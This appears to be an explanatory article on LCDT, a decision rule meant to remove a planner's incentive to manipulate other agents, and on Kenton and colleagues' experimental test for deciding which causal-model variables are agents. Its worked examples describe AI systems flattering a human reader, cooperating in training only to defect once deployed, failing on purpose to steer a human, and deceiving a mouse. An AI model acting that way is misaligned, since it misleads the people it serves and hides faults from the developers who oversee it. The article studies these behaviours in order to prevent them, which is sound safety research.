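# Identifying which parts of a causal model count as agents

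## Why a planner that ignores its influence on agents must be told which variables are agents

In AI safety research, an agent is roughly a system that chooses its actions for the effects they will have. People are agents, and companies and some AI systems may be too. An AI system that works among other agents can often achieve its goals by influencing them. It can flatter a supervisor, mislead a customer, or behave well only while somebody is checking. One family of proposals tries to remove the motive for this rather than detect the behaviour. The AI system, called the planner here, chooses its actions using a causal model of its surroundings. Before it chooses, a rule deletes from the model any effect its actions have on other agents' decisions. Deceiving someone then has no point, because in the edited model that person does the same thing whether or not they are deceived.

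To apply a rule of this kind, somebody, or some procedure, must first mark which of the model's variables are the decisions of agents, because the marks determine where to delete. In textbook examples, the modeller supplies them. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, observe that modellers often do so with little justification, and that mistakes at this stage lead to mistakes in the safety analysis. Their criterion, one of several available, depends on whether a system would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

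### Causal models and the three kinds of node

A causal model consists of variables and rules for how each one depends on its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame. An arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. With the knob at 3 and everything else in place, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

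Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, which overrides its usual rule and leaves all the other rules unchanged. If someone forces the flame to 1 by some means other than the gas, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays at 3. The intervention breaks the arrows that point into the flame, so it can change variables downstream of the flame but not upstream. A planner can therefore use a causal model to choose between actions, by treating each available action as an intervention and computing its effects. If the rules are probabilistic, the planner computes the probability of each outcome.

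The grill model contains no agents. To represent choices, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) sorts variables into three kinds. A decision node is a variable whose value an agent chooses, and an arrow into it represents information the agent has when choosing. A utility node is a quantity the agent tries to maximize. The remaining variables are chance nodes (called structure nodes in the paper), which simply follow their rules. If there are several agents, the labels must also show which agent each decision and utility belongs to, and the result is a game graph.

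The rest of this section uses a small example in which an AI system writes a report for a human reader, who then decides whether to approve it.

Report → Accuracy

Report → Display → Approval → Bonus

Report is the planner's decision node, and its options are an honest report and a flattering one. Display is a chance node for the text on the reader's screen. Approval is the reader's decision node. Accuracy and Bonus are the planner's utility nodes. In a game graph alone, a decision node has no rule until its owner picks a policy. The planner needs a rule for Approval to predict the reader, so its causal model includes one, which gives the probability that the reader approves given the text on the screen.

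Causal decision theory is a long-established account of how to choose with such a model. It scores each act by its expected utility, the sum over possible outcomes of their utility times their probability:

EU(act) = Σ P(state if act) × U(act and state)

Causal decision theory has a distinctive reading of "if", which counts what an act causes and ignores what the act is only evidence of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, two isolated players who know that they think alike. When one of them cooperates, that is excellent evidence that the other will too, but it does not cause the other to cooperate. Causal decision theory therefore keeps the other player's chance of cooperating the same whatever the first one does, and recommends not cooperating.

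### The LCDT rule, step by step

Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) goes further by holding the other player's behaviour constant even when the act causes it. Shimi and Hubinger (2021) developed it in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* out of concern about deception. They doubted that anyone could define deception precisely enough to forbid only deception, or recognise it in a system more capable than its overseers. So they looked for a broader restriction that would rule out deception along with some harmless behaviour.

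An LCDT planner chooses as follows.

1. It takes its causal model and makes a copy to edit.
2. In the copy, it finds every path that leads from its present decision to any other decision node, and deletes the last link of each. Its own future decisions count as other decision nodes.
3. It gives each node that has lost a link a new distribution, one that no longer depends on the present choice. For this it needs a fixed prior over its own action, meaning a set of probabilities for what it will do. It works out how the other agent would respond to each action and averages the responses, weighted by the prior.
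4. It computes the expected utility of each action in the edited copy, picks the best, and carries it out in the real world.

The position of the cut determines which effects the planner ignores. In the example, the cut removes Display → Approval but leaves Report → Display, so the planner still predicts correctly what will appear on the screen and ignores only the reader's response to it. In the discussion under the post, Hubinger pointed out that an LCDT planner will still aim at a variable downstream of an agent if it can reach that variable by a route that does not pass through any agent. The edits also apply only when the planner is choosing an action. The full model keeps its links, so the planner can keep learning how people actually respond to it.

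The list includes the planner's own later decisions because a planner able to steer its later self could start a deception now and leave the later self to finish it, or could rewrite itself to follow some other decision rule. With the links to those later decisions removed, the planner calculates that changing its own decision procedure would make no difference. Shimi and Hubinger suppose that it will then do whatever takes the least effort, which is to leave itself as it is.

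Step 3 is the least settled. Koen Holtman, who has designed related planners, noted that Shimi and Hubinger's post does not specify whether the prior may account for events before the decision. He was inclined to treat this as an adjustable setting that trades off suppressing manipulation against the planner's performance.

### An honest report and a flattering one

Suppose an honest report scores 1 for accuracy and a flattering one scores 0. The reader's approval is worth 5 to the planner, and the reader approves with probability 0.2 after an honest report and 0.9 after a flattering one.

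Under causal decision theory, the honest report scores 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.0 and the flattering report scores 0 + 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, so the planner flatters. Its reasoning is correct, because the reader does respond to flattery and the gain of 3.5 in expected approval outweighs the loss of 1 in accuracy.

LCDT replaces the two approval probabilities with a single number. If the prior probability of honesty is h, that number is 0.2h + 0.9(1 − h). Because it is the same for both reports, the bonus adds the same amount to each, so the only difference between them is the 1 for accuracy.

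| Rule | Chance of approval, honest | Chance of approval, flattering | Value of honest report | Value of flattering report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| LCDT, h = 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| LCDT, h = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| LCDT, h = 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

An honest report has the highest expected value in every LCDT row, by exactly 1. Most of these values are wrong as forecasts. With an even prior, for example, the planner expects 3.75 from an honest report that will actually yield 2.0 on average. These errors are deliberate, since LCDT works by making the planner misjudge its influence on agents.

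Everitt and colleagues explain in general terms why the cut removes the planner's motive to influence Approval. In the uncut model, the best choice is the flattering report, with a value of 4.5. If Approval responded as though the report had been honest and nothing else changed, the value would fall to 1.0. Because the two values differ, the planner has what they call an instrumental control incentive over Approval, meaning that influencing Approval is a means to utility. They prove that in a model with one decision (as here, where the reader's response rule is given), such an incentive is possible only if a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility node. Deleting Display → Approval breaks the only such path in this model.

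The prior drops out of the comparison only because accuracy and bonus are added together. Suppose instead that approval is worth 8 after a flattering report and 5 after an honest one, perhaps because flattering reports, once approved, attract a larger budget. If p is the fixed chance of approval, honesty is now worth 1 + 5p and flattery 8p, so flattery wins whenever p exceeds one third. With the probabilities above, that happens for any h below about 0.81. The planner isn't trying to win the reader over, since it treats the chance of approval as fixed and picks the report that gains most from it. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that the prior can matter when the planner affects some later variable through a path with no agents on it and another agent acts on the same variable.

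### What the rule is supposed to guarantee

Hubinger explained in the discussion that LCDT aims to produce a planner that is never deceptive, but does not make it well behaved. The aim is for the planner to misbehave in deployment if and only if it also misbehaves in training, where its developers can see the fault and correct it. An LCDT planner with bad goals should show them early, because it has no reason to hide them.

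Shimi and Hubinger test the idea on a problem they adapted from a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. A planner passes through training nodes, each with an overseer, and then deployment nodes without one. It can cooperate or defect at each node. It forgets where it has been and cannot tell the two kinds of node apart. Defecting in training yields 1 and ends the run, while defecting in deployment yields 4. Cooperating yields 0 and moves the planner to the next node.

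A planner that takes the overseer into account has a reason to cooperate some of the time, because cooperating in training may get it to deployment. With one training node and one deployment node, a planner that defects with probability d expects a total of d + 4d(1 − d), which is highest at d = 5/8. (Shimi and Hubinger quote one third as the usual answer for this case; with either figure, the planner conceals its intentions on some runs.) An LCDT planner cuts the link to the overseer, so it concludes that nothing it does in training will make a difference and that defecting in deployment will benefit it. It therefore defects every time, including in training.

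That is the desired result, odd as it sounds. But the argument depends on the planner not knowing whether it is in training or deployment. By the same reasoning, a planner that could recognise training would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting there, so it might cooperate for no reason and then defect once deployed. This would not be deception, since the planner would not be trying to mislead anyone, but it would still catch the developers out. The "if and only if" is therefore safest where the planner cannot distinguish the two settings, or where bad behaviour in training has some payoff that does not run through an agent. It also assumes that training offers the same opportunities to misbehave as deployment, because a fault will not show up in training if the opportunity it needs never arises there.

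The post's second test does not depend on forgetfulness. The planner has to imitate a human over several rounds. If it fails on purpose in all the early rounds, the human copies it in the last one, where the payoff is large. A planner using causal decision theory therefore fails on purpose. LCDT removes every link from the early rounds to the human's last move, so a planner using it imitates as well as it can in every round. LCDT is also mainly intended for imitation, especially of HCH, an idealised adviser consisting of a human who can consult simulated copies of the same arrangement.

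### Where the tags come from

In all these examples, LCDT makes its cut in the right place because the problem specifies which nodes are agents. Shimi and Hubinger draw human decisions in the same shape as the planner's own and explain that they assume the model is annotated this way. LCDT must be given the nodes that represent agents' decisions, and they write that "all its guarantees disappear if this condition is void". Their example is a human modelled as an assembly of parts, none of which is an agent.

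The annotation, or tag, tells the planner that a variable is an agent's decision, so that links into it are cut. Holtman remarked that tagging may be easy in a hand-built model of a game. In a model learned from data, it may be hard even to see what to tag. A single variable might represent the state of a whole room, including its vases, conveyor belt and people. Tagging that variable would stop the planner from accounting for its effect on the vases, but leaving it untagged would leave the planner free to influence the people. Someone could split the variable in two, but would first have to work out which part of it represents the people.

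Shimi and Hubinger suggest two ways a planner might come to tag agents, though neither is a worked-out method. A system that learns from a great deal of human writing might form the concept of an agent on its own, since the texts rely on it, and might apply the tags by default. Or developers might train the planner to imitate how people attribute beliefs and goals to things. People do this too freely, so the planner would tend to tag too many variables rather than too few, which Shimi and Hubinger consider the more cautious error.

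Other rules of this kind also depend on designers to label variables. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) has designers declare part of the world "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and open to deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The planner then scores each action with the delicate part held to the values it would have taken under some default behaviour. In the paper's simplest example, a person blocks the short path to an ice-cream cone. The planner earns 1 by taking the long path, or 10 by shoving the person into a river and taking the short one. An ordinary planner shoves the person and collects 10. If the person's position is declared delicate and held at "on the path", the short path is worth nothing, so the planner takes the long path for 1. Without that declaration, the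 rule reduces to ordinary planning and the planner shoves the person.

Even when the agents are declared correctly, a planner with no incentive to change them may still do so as a side effect. In a simulated recommender system, Farquhar and colleagues' method slowed the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it. Some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw.

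### Missed agents and false tags

A tag can be wrong in two basic ways. One is a missed agent, where an agent's decision is left untagged and the planner still counts on influencing it. If Approval loses its tag in the report example, LCDT finds no other decision node downstream, cuts nothing, and computes 2.0 for honesty and 4.5 for flattery, exactly as causal decision theory does. The planner then chooses flattery even though it has applied LCDT correctly, so checking only that it runs LCDT would not reveal the problem.

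The planner can still choose flattery when only some agents are untagged. Suppose two readers see the same report, each reader's approval is worth 2.5, and both respond as before, but only one is tagged. The tagged reader adds the same amount to both options. Leaving that amount out, the planner computes 1 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 1.5 for honesty and 2.5 × 0.9 = 2.25 for flattery, so it writes a flattering report that both readers see. Holtman's view was that an imperfect set of tags would still suppress some forms of manipulation. This is true where the planner can treat people separately. If it had written each reader a separate report, the tagged reader would have received an honest one. But when one action reaches several people, missing a single agent can be enough to expose the others to manipulation too.

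A false tag marks something as an agent's decision when it isn't, so the planner ignores real effects that run through it. Suppose an automatic length check replaces the human reader. A full report earns 1 for completeness and a short one earns 0. Passing the check is worth another 5, and the probability of passing is 0.2 for a full report and 0.9 for a short one. The sensible choice is the short report, which earns 4.5 on average and deceives nobody. If the check is tagged, the planner treats the verdict as something it cannot influence and submits the full report. With an even prior over the two report lengths, it expects to earn 3.75, but it gets 2.0 on average, less than half of what was available.

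The length-check case has the same numbers as the human-reader case and, apart from the names, the same graph. But the planner should ignore the 0.7 difference in the chance of success with the human reader and act on it with the length check. The justification for tagging a node as an agent therefore has to come from facts about what the node represents, beyond the arrows and probabilities.

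## A mouse and a piece of cheese: testing for agency by changing what actions lead to

Suppose the office announces that every approved report will now go straight to customers. A human reader who hears this will probably become stricter, because approving a bad report now does more harm. The automatic length check will pass the same reports as before. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule a system uses to pick an action given what it knows.

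Influence alone does not make something an agent on this definition. Rain makes a man's grass greener, just as he does when he turns on his sprinkler, but rain is not an agent. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later restatement of the idea, treats adaptation as more important than the range of a system's possible actions or the size of its influence.

### The rules behind the variables

Kenton and colleagues' smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse heads left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it headed for with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

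Choice → Position → Cheese

A mouse that heads right can find the cheese in two ways. Either it arrives on the right and the cheese is there, or it slips to the left and the cheese happens to be there instead:

Heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Heading left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

So the mouse should head right. If the experimenter lowers q to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will head left. Making the ice more slippery has the same effect. If q is back at 0.9 but p drops to 0.25, heading right succeeds only 30% of the time, so the mouse should head left because it will usually slide to the right.

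The advantage of heading right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.40 at the original values. It changes sign only when one of the two probabilities crosses one half. Raising p from 0.75 to 0.95 increases the advantage to 0.72 but does not change the best policy. An experimenter who tried only such changes would see no adaptation and might conclude that the mouse was not an agent.

The graph above doesn't include p, q or the mouse's policy, so Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable. The mechanism variable represents the rule by which the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. For Position, this is the slip rule, fixed by p; for Cheese, it is the cheese rule, fixed by q; and for Choice, it is the mouse's policy. Each mechanism variable has an arrow to the variable it governs.

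They also allow arrows between mechanism variables. Many causal modellers rule these out, on the usual assumption that changing one mechanism does not change another. The physical law relating altitude to air temperature, for example, is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. A policy is an exception, because the mouse chooses it based on p and q. The full graph therefore has arrows from the slip rule and the cheese rule to the policy. These run opposite to the ordinary arrows, from the consequences of the choice back to the rule for making it.

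### Changes made before and after the policy is fixed

An experiment on q is informative only if the mouse has a chance to adapt to the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before agents settle on their policies, which the agents can adapt to, from interventions made afterwards, which they can't.

Suppose the experimenter puts the mouse in the middle square every day, and the mouse learns only from previous days. If the experimenter intervenes on the cheese rule by moving the cheese to the left permanently, the mouse has time to learn this, and the experimenter records its policy once its habits have settled. If the cheese moves for only one day after the habits have settled, the mouse heads right as usual.

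With q lowered to 0.1, the mouse finds the cheese 30% of the time if the change comes after it has fixed its policy, and 70% of the time if the change comes before. An experimenter can detect an arrow into the policy only by making the change before the policy is fixed. Lifting the mouse into the left-hand square once changes Position but not the slip rule, so the mouse's policy should not change.

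Some agents can learn of a change without training. Kenton and colleagues point out that a person can be told about it, which is one reason their test classifies people as agents so reliably.

### Telling the goal from the means

The mouse's policy responds to both the slip rule and the cheese rule, but the mouse wants the cheese and cares which square it reaches only because the cheese may be there. Kenton and colleagues recover this difference from experiments using what they call a structural mechanism intervention. It changes a variable's rule so that the variable ignores its direct causes, and it lets agents adapt to the change. For example, an experimenter could carry the mouse to the right-hand square every day, whichever way it headed, or feed it cheese wherever it ends up.

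A terminal edge is a link between two mechanism variables that shows a policy responding to a variable for that variable's own sake. Take any two variables V and W, where the rule for V responds to the rule for W. The link from W's rule to V's rule is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. V's rule can still respond to W's rule after the experimenter has made everything that W directly affects ignore W.
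2. V's rule never responds to W's rule once the experimenter has made everything that V directly affects ignore V.

(The paper's informal explanation gets the second condition the wrong way round, as Roman Leventov pointed out in a long comment under Kenton and colleagues' post about the work. The formal definition requires the response to stop.)

If the rules involve no chance, the slip rule and the cheese rule have four possible settings each, so we can check every combination. The table gives the mouse's best choice for each one. "Either" means that both choices have the same result.

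| Where the mouse ends up | Cheese only on the right | Cheese only on the left | Cheese in both squares | No cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The side it headed for | right | left | either | either |
| The opposite side | left | right | either | either |
| Always on the left | either | either | either | either |
| Always on the right | either | either | either | either |

The first link to test runs from the cheese rule to the policy. Nothing in the model depends on Cheese, so the first condition requires no disconnecting. Moving the cheese from right to left changes the best choice in the top row, so the link meets this condition. For the second condition, the experimenter must make Position ignore the mouse's choice, which gives the bottom two rows. In those rows, the mouse's choice makes no difference wherever the cheese is, so the mouse has no reason to change its policy. The link therefore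 meets both conditions and is terminal.

The link from the slip rule to the policy fails the first condition. For this link, the experimenter has to make Cheese independent of Position, which gives the last two columns. The mouse then gets the same amount of cheese wherever it slides, so changing the slip rule gives it no reason to behave differently. The same is true with the original probabilities if the mouse receives cheese on 90% of days regardless of its position, because both choices are then worth 0.9 for every value of p.

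The second condition also excludes links that have nothing to do with goals. Suppose the cheese leaves grease on the floor, so the floor becomes more slippery when the experimenter supplies more cheese. The slip rule now responds to the cheese rule, but it would respond in the same way even if the mouse's position had no effect on whether it got cheese. The link is therefore not terminal, so the floor does not count as an agent trying to obtain cheese.

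### From experiments to a labelled graph

Algorithm 1 finds all the arrows and then works out which of them are terminal. It treats ordinary variables and mechanism variables alike at first:

1. For every ordered pair of variables W and V, hold all the other variables fixed, change W, and check whether the probabilities for V change. If they do for any combination of settings, draw an arrow from W to V.
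2. Check that every ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism variable pointing to it, and that no ordinary variable points to a mechanism variable. If either check fails, stop and report an error.
3. For each arrow between mechanism variables, test the two conditions above and label the arrow terminal if it passes both.

Holding everything else fixed ensures that each arrow stands for a direct effect. The mouse's policy affects whether it gets the cheese, but only through Choice and Position. Once the experimenter fixes those two, changing the policy has no effect on Cheese, so Algorithm 1 draws no arrow between the policy and Cheese.

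The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs. Algorithm 1 finds seven arrows. Two connect the ordinary variables, three each run from a mechanism variable to the variable it governs, and two run from the slip rule and the cheese rule to the policy. Only the arrow from the cheese rule to the policy is terminal.

Algorithm 2 converts this result into a game graph without further experiments. A variable is a decision if its mechanism variable has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility if its mechanism variable has an outgoing one. Everything else is a chance node. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. For the mouse, this makes Choice a decision, Cheese a utility and Position a chance node, which is the graph most people would have drawn. For a planner using LCDT in the same room,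 the algorithm would tag only Choice.

### What Theorem 1 assumes and proves

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct game graph under five assumptions:

1. Causal routes from decisions to utilities tie each agent's decisions and utilities into one connected group, which contains at least one of each and has no such connection to any other agent's group. Two agents who share a single utility break this assumption.
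2. Every agent finds out about every change in the rules and responds in the best way available, given what the other agents do, in every situation it could face.
3. When two policies are equally good, an agent always chooses between them in the same way.
4. Only decisions have mechanism variables with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can replace any variable's rule with any deterministic function of its direct causes.

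By Theorem 1, if all five hold, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 returns the true game graph, with the right arrows, labels and division into agents.

The proof begins with the arrows. An arrow into a decision represents information that an agent might ignore. The fifth assumption lets the experimenter impose a policy that uses all of the information, so every such arrow shows up as a causal effect.

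The proof that the procedure finds every decision uses an experiment for each one. By the first assumption, some route leads from the decision to one of the agent's utilities without passing through another utility. The experimenter uses the fifth assumption to make each variable on the route copy the one before it, so that the agent gets 1 for choosing "1" and 0 for choosing "0". By the second assumption, the agent chooses "1". The experimenter then reverses the rule for the utility and cuts off anything that depends on the utility. The agent switches to "0", which satisfies the first condition for a terminal edge. If the decision has no effects, every policy is equally good, and by the third assumption the agent keeps the same one, which satisfies the second condition.

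The other half of the argument, that nothing else gets the label "decision", depends on the fourth assumption, which is that only decisions have mechanism variables with incoming terminal edges. Algorithm 2 labels a variable a decision exactly when its mechanism variable has such an edge, so this is the same as assuming that Algorithm 2 never applies the label wrongly. For a planner that takes its tags from this procedure, the theorem therefore proves that no agents will be missed, but assumes that no tags will be false. Kenton and colleagues present the assumption as a weak form of the usual principle that mechanisms are independent. The assumption is reasonable for ice, but less obviously so for manufactured things.

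Utilities need a separate argument, which relies less on the fourth assumption. If a variable is not a utility, and the experimenter has cut off everything that depends on it, then changing its rule cannot affect how much utility any agent expects. By the second and third assumptions, no agent changes its policy, so the variable's rule has no outgoing terminal edge. The first assumption then ensures that the groups of connected decisions and utilities match the actual agents.

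Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which Algorithm 2 will find a given decision but may label other things as decisions too. The model must include the agent's utility or a variable on the path to it, and this variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make a change that alters the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. If the agent cannot respond, the likely error is instead a missed agent.

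### The cost of the experiments

Algorithm 1 can rule out an arrow between two variables only after trying every combination of settings of the other variables, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the square of the number of variables. When a commenter asked how much computation the method would need, Zachary Kenton estimated under the post that the running time would grow only with the square, as the number of pairs does, though he had not looked into it in detail.

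Suppose there are N variables, including the mechanism variables, and each has two settings. Each experiment fixes all the variables except one and observes that one, so there are N × 2^(N−1) possible experiments.

| Ordinary variables | Total with mechanism variables | Ordered pairs | Possible experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 30 | 192 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 | 5,120 |
| 10 | 20 | 380 | about 10 million |
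| 20 | 40 | 1,560 | about 22 trillion |

The search for an arrow stops as soon as it finds an effect, so a densely connected system would need fewer experiments than this. But most pairs of variables in most models have no arrow between them, and those pairs need the full search. Mechanism variables also need more than two settings. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause can follow 4 deterministic rules, as in the mouse table. With three such causes it can follow 256, and with four, 65,536. Under the fifth assumption, the experimenter can use any of these rules, and each experiment that changes a rule has to last until every agent has learned about the change.

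Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their search is not necessarily the most efficient one. Faster methods of causal discovery exist, especially for the ordinary variables, whose arrows never form a loop, but these methods usually assume more about the system. Kenton also suggested coarse-graining, or describing the system with fewer variables that each stand for several of the original ones. He expected a coarser model to still show whether any agent was present, but not to preserve the number of agents or which variables counted as decisions. That would be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a system contains an agent, but LCDT requires knowing which variables are decisions.

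### Agents that are slow to adapt

The second assumption is that agents respond perfectly to every change in the rules. The model represents only the policy an agent ends up with, and leaves out both the learning process and the time it takes. In an actual experiment, somebody has to decide when the agent has finished adapting, and Kenton and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, finishing would take infinitely many trials.

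Suppose the mouse heads for the side where it has seen the cheese more often over its whole life. After 100 days with q = 0.9, it has seen the cheese on the right about 90 times. The experimenter then lowers q to 0.1. Fifty days later, the mouse has seen the cheese on the right about 95 times out of 150, so it still heads right. It switches only about 100 days after the change, when the counts for the two sides are level. If the first phase had lasted 1,000 days, the switch would take about 1,000 days. A mouse that remembered only the last 20 days would switch after about 10. The experimenter therefore can't choose a safe waiting time without already knowing something about how the animal learns.

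An experimenter who stops too early misses an agent. Suppose a robot in the same room plans with LCDT and gains 1 if the mouse ends up on the left. It can lay a false scent of cheese there, which makes the mouse head left but lowers the robot's reward by 0.1. If the experimenter stopped after 50 days and left Choice untagged, the robot calculates an expected reward of 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 for laying the scent and 0.25 for doing nothing, so it deceives the mouse. If Choice is tagged, the robot treats the mouse's choice as unaffected by the scent. Laying the scent would then lose 0.1 and gain nothing, so the robot leaves the mouse alone.

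AI systems often fail to notice that their surroundings have changed. *AdaExploreBench* (October 2026) tests language-model agents in environments whose rules change. In 36.3% of the episodes where the comparison was possible, the agents described the environment identically before and after a change. For one model, GPT-6-Luna, the figure was 65.6%. A system that hasn't noticed a change is unlikely to adapt to it, though the agents' descriptions may not match their policies exactly.

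The test can still work despite such lapses. If an agent notices in only four runs out of ten that the cheese has moved, the share of runs in which it heads right falls from 100% to 60%, and an experimenter with enough runs will see the difference. But the test no longer gives a clear yes or no. Algorithm 1 checks whether two probability distributions are different, and two finite sets of results nearly always differ slightly, so the experimenter has to decide how large a difference counts. The game graph then represents a slight response and a complete reversal in the same way, because it shows only whether a variable is a decision.

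The third assumption rules out random drift, which can also cause errors. When the experimenter disconnects the mouse's choice from its position, both choices are equally good, and a real animal may fall into different habits in different runs. Someone comparing runs might mistake this difference for a response to the cheese. The link would then seem to fail the second condition, and Choice would no longer be classified as a decision. Averaging over many runs would help but would require more experiments.

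### Dividing the variables beforehand

Before running the test, the experimenter has to decide which things are variables and which are the rules that govern them. Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Agent Incentives*, argued in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post that the test works well once this division exists, but that a physical system does not come with one. The experimenter needs to know what counts as a policy, and whether anything that shapes the policy represents the effects of the system's actions, since an action can't literally influence the rule that produced it. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and how accurate an ant's picture of a coming battle must be before it counts as a reason to fight. He doubted that such questions have right answers, and concluded that the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do it.

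Tom Everitt, another of the paper's authors, agreed that the formalism relies on the division. He replied that repeated interaction supplies one naturally, and referred Carey to an appendix on a learner that repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward. The derivation goes like this:

1. Draw two rounds, each with a choice, a reward and a rule for each of them. The policy in round two depends on what the learner chose and received in round one.
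2. Remove the choice and the reward of round one from the graph. The reward rule of round one used to affect the later policy through the reward itself, and now has a direct arrow to it.
3. Merge the two reward rules into one and the two policies into one. Changing a merged rule means changing it in both rounds, while observing it means looking at round two.

The result is a single round in which an arrow runs from the reward rule to the policy, and Algorithm 2 correctly labels the choice a decision and the reward a utility. The arrow can seem to run from a consequence back to the policy that caused it because the consequences occurred in earlier rounds.

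This answers Carey for systems that face the same situation repeatedly and change their policy only between rounds, but not for an agent that reconsiders partway through a round. Leventov objected in the longer comment thread that people, and other agents capable of reflection, can change their policy in response to a single event, and that other agents may foresee this and plan for it. Modelling such an agent requires an arrow from an ordinary variable to a mechanism variable, which makes Algorithm 1 stop with an error. The experimenter could instead describe the reconsideration as part of one larger policy that specifies what to do after each event. Both descriptions can be accurate, but they differ in what would count as a change of policy.

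If the mouse can see the cheese before it chooses, its best policy at p = 0.75 is to head for the cheese, whatever the value of q. When the cheese moves from mostly right to mostly left, the mouse behaves differently on most days but follows the same rule, so the link from the placement of the cheese to the policy disappears. The experimenter can still find the agent by making the ice so bad that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, or by rewarding it for reaching the empty square. Either change would teach it to head away from the cheese. But the more an agent can observe within a single trial, the more it can adapt without changing its policy, and the experimenter then has to find a change that this policy doesn't already handle.

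More recent work still requires an initial choice. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) gives an explicit account, which the mouse model lacks, of how a system and its environment affect each other from one moment to the next. It too uses interventions to measure influence in each direction, but an observer must first specify which part of the world is the system and which is the environment. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such a choice is unavoidable, and that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. If they are right, a designer who takes tags from an experiment also relies on the frame used by whoever set it up.

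### Whether anyone has run the test

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that runs Algorithms 1 and 2 on a trained AI system. The closest experiments change a system's surroundings for other purposes. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) presents six case studies in which analysts manipulate the environment of artificial agents to find out what drives their behaviour, because observation alone is not enough to determine this. The analysts assume that the systems are agents.

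*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer. The researchers altered a language-model agent's environment in controlled ways and compared its moves with the best possible ones. They also examined its internal activations and recovered beliefs about the locations of the agent and its goal, as well as plans several steps long. This is evidence about how well the agent pursues a goal the researchers had in mind, whereas the adaptation test would have to identify the goal and the decisions without being given either in advance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) and *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) also ran experiments, but their measures do not depend on whether a policy changes when its effects change.

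A small experiment with a simulated learner looks feasible. To fill in the mouse table, an experimenter would train the learner from scratch under each of the 16 combinations of rules and record which way it headed. Kenton and colleagues suggest using software simulations because experiments in them require few resources. Retraining a large language model from scratch for every setting of every rule is not feasible, so the experimenter would have to decide whether telling the model about a change is an acceptable substitute.

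Everitt did not regard the missing runs as a serious problem. He wrote in the discussion that the work was mainly meant to clarify concepts, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". After another commenter objected that the paper repeatedly refers to experiments and empirical data, Everitt conceded that he had put it slightly too strongly. He still held that an algorithm to list all the agents in one's environment is "not possible, at least not yet". In his view, the experiment only needs to be possible in principle. In a later abstract of the paper, which came out as a journal article in 2023, Kenton and colleagues are more guarded than in the original. They describe their algorithm as discovering agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

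An experiment that is possible only in principle can still help someone who is drawing a causal model by hand. The designer of the report-writing system can ask whether the reader would apply a different standard if approval had different consequences, ask the same about the length check, and tag the two accordingly without running the experiment. If the model is learned from data, it may be hard even to see what to tag, and the designer would also have to find out how to change the rule behind each variable.

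## A rock that blocks a pipe: tests that ask how well a goal explains behaviour

Suppose a rock rolls into a drainpipe and happens to be the right size to block it. Kenton and colleagues use this example to show what the adaptation test rules out. If the pipe had been wider, the rock would still have been the same size, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes the test, because it would have charged a different price if its customers had been more price-sensitive.

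Reaching this verdict requires an experiment, or at least a reliable guess about its result. Other criteria require only a record of what a system did. Under them, the system counts as an agent if a goal explains that record well. This would suit a designer who has logs of a system's behaviour but cannot change its surroundings. But these criteria can wrongly count a rock that blocks a pipe as an agent, because the goal of blocking the pipe explains the rock's size very well.

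### The intentional stance

These criteria draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. For Dennett, it is reasonable to say that a system has goals if saying so helps predict its behaviour.

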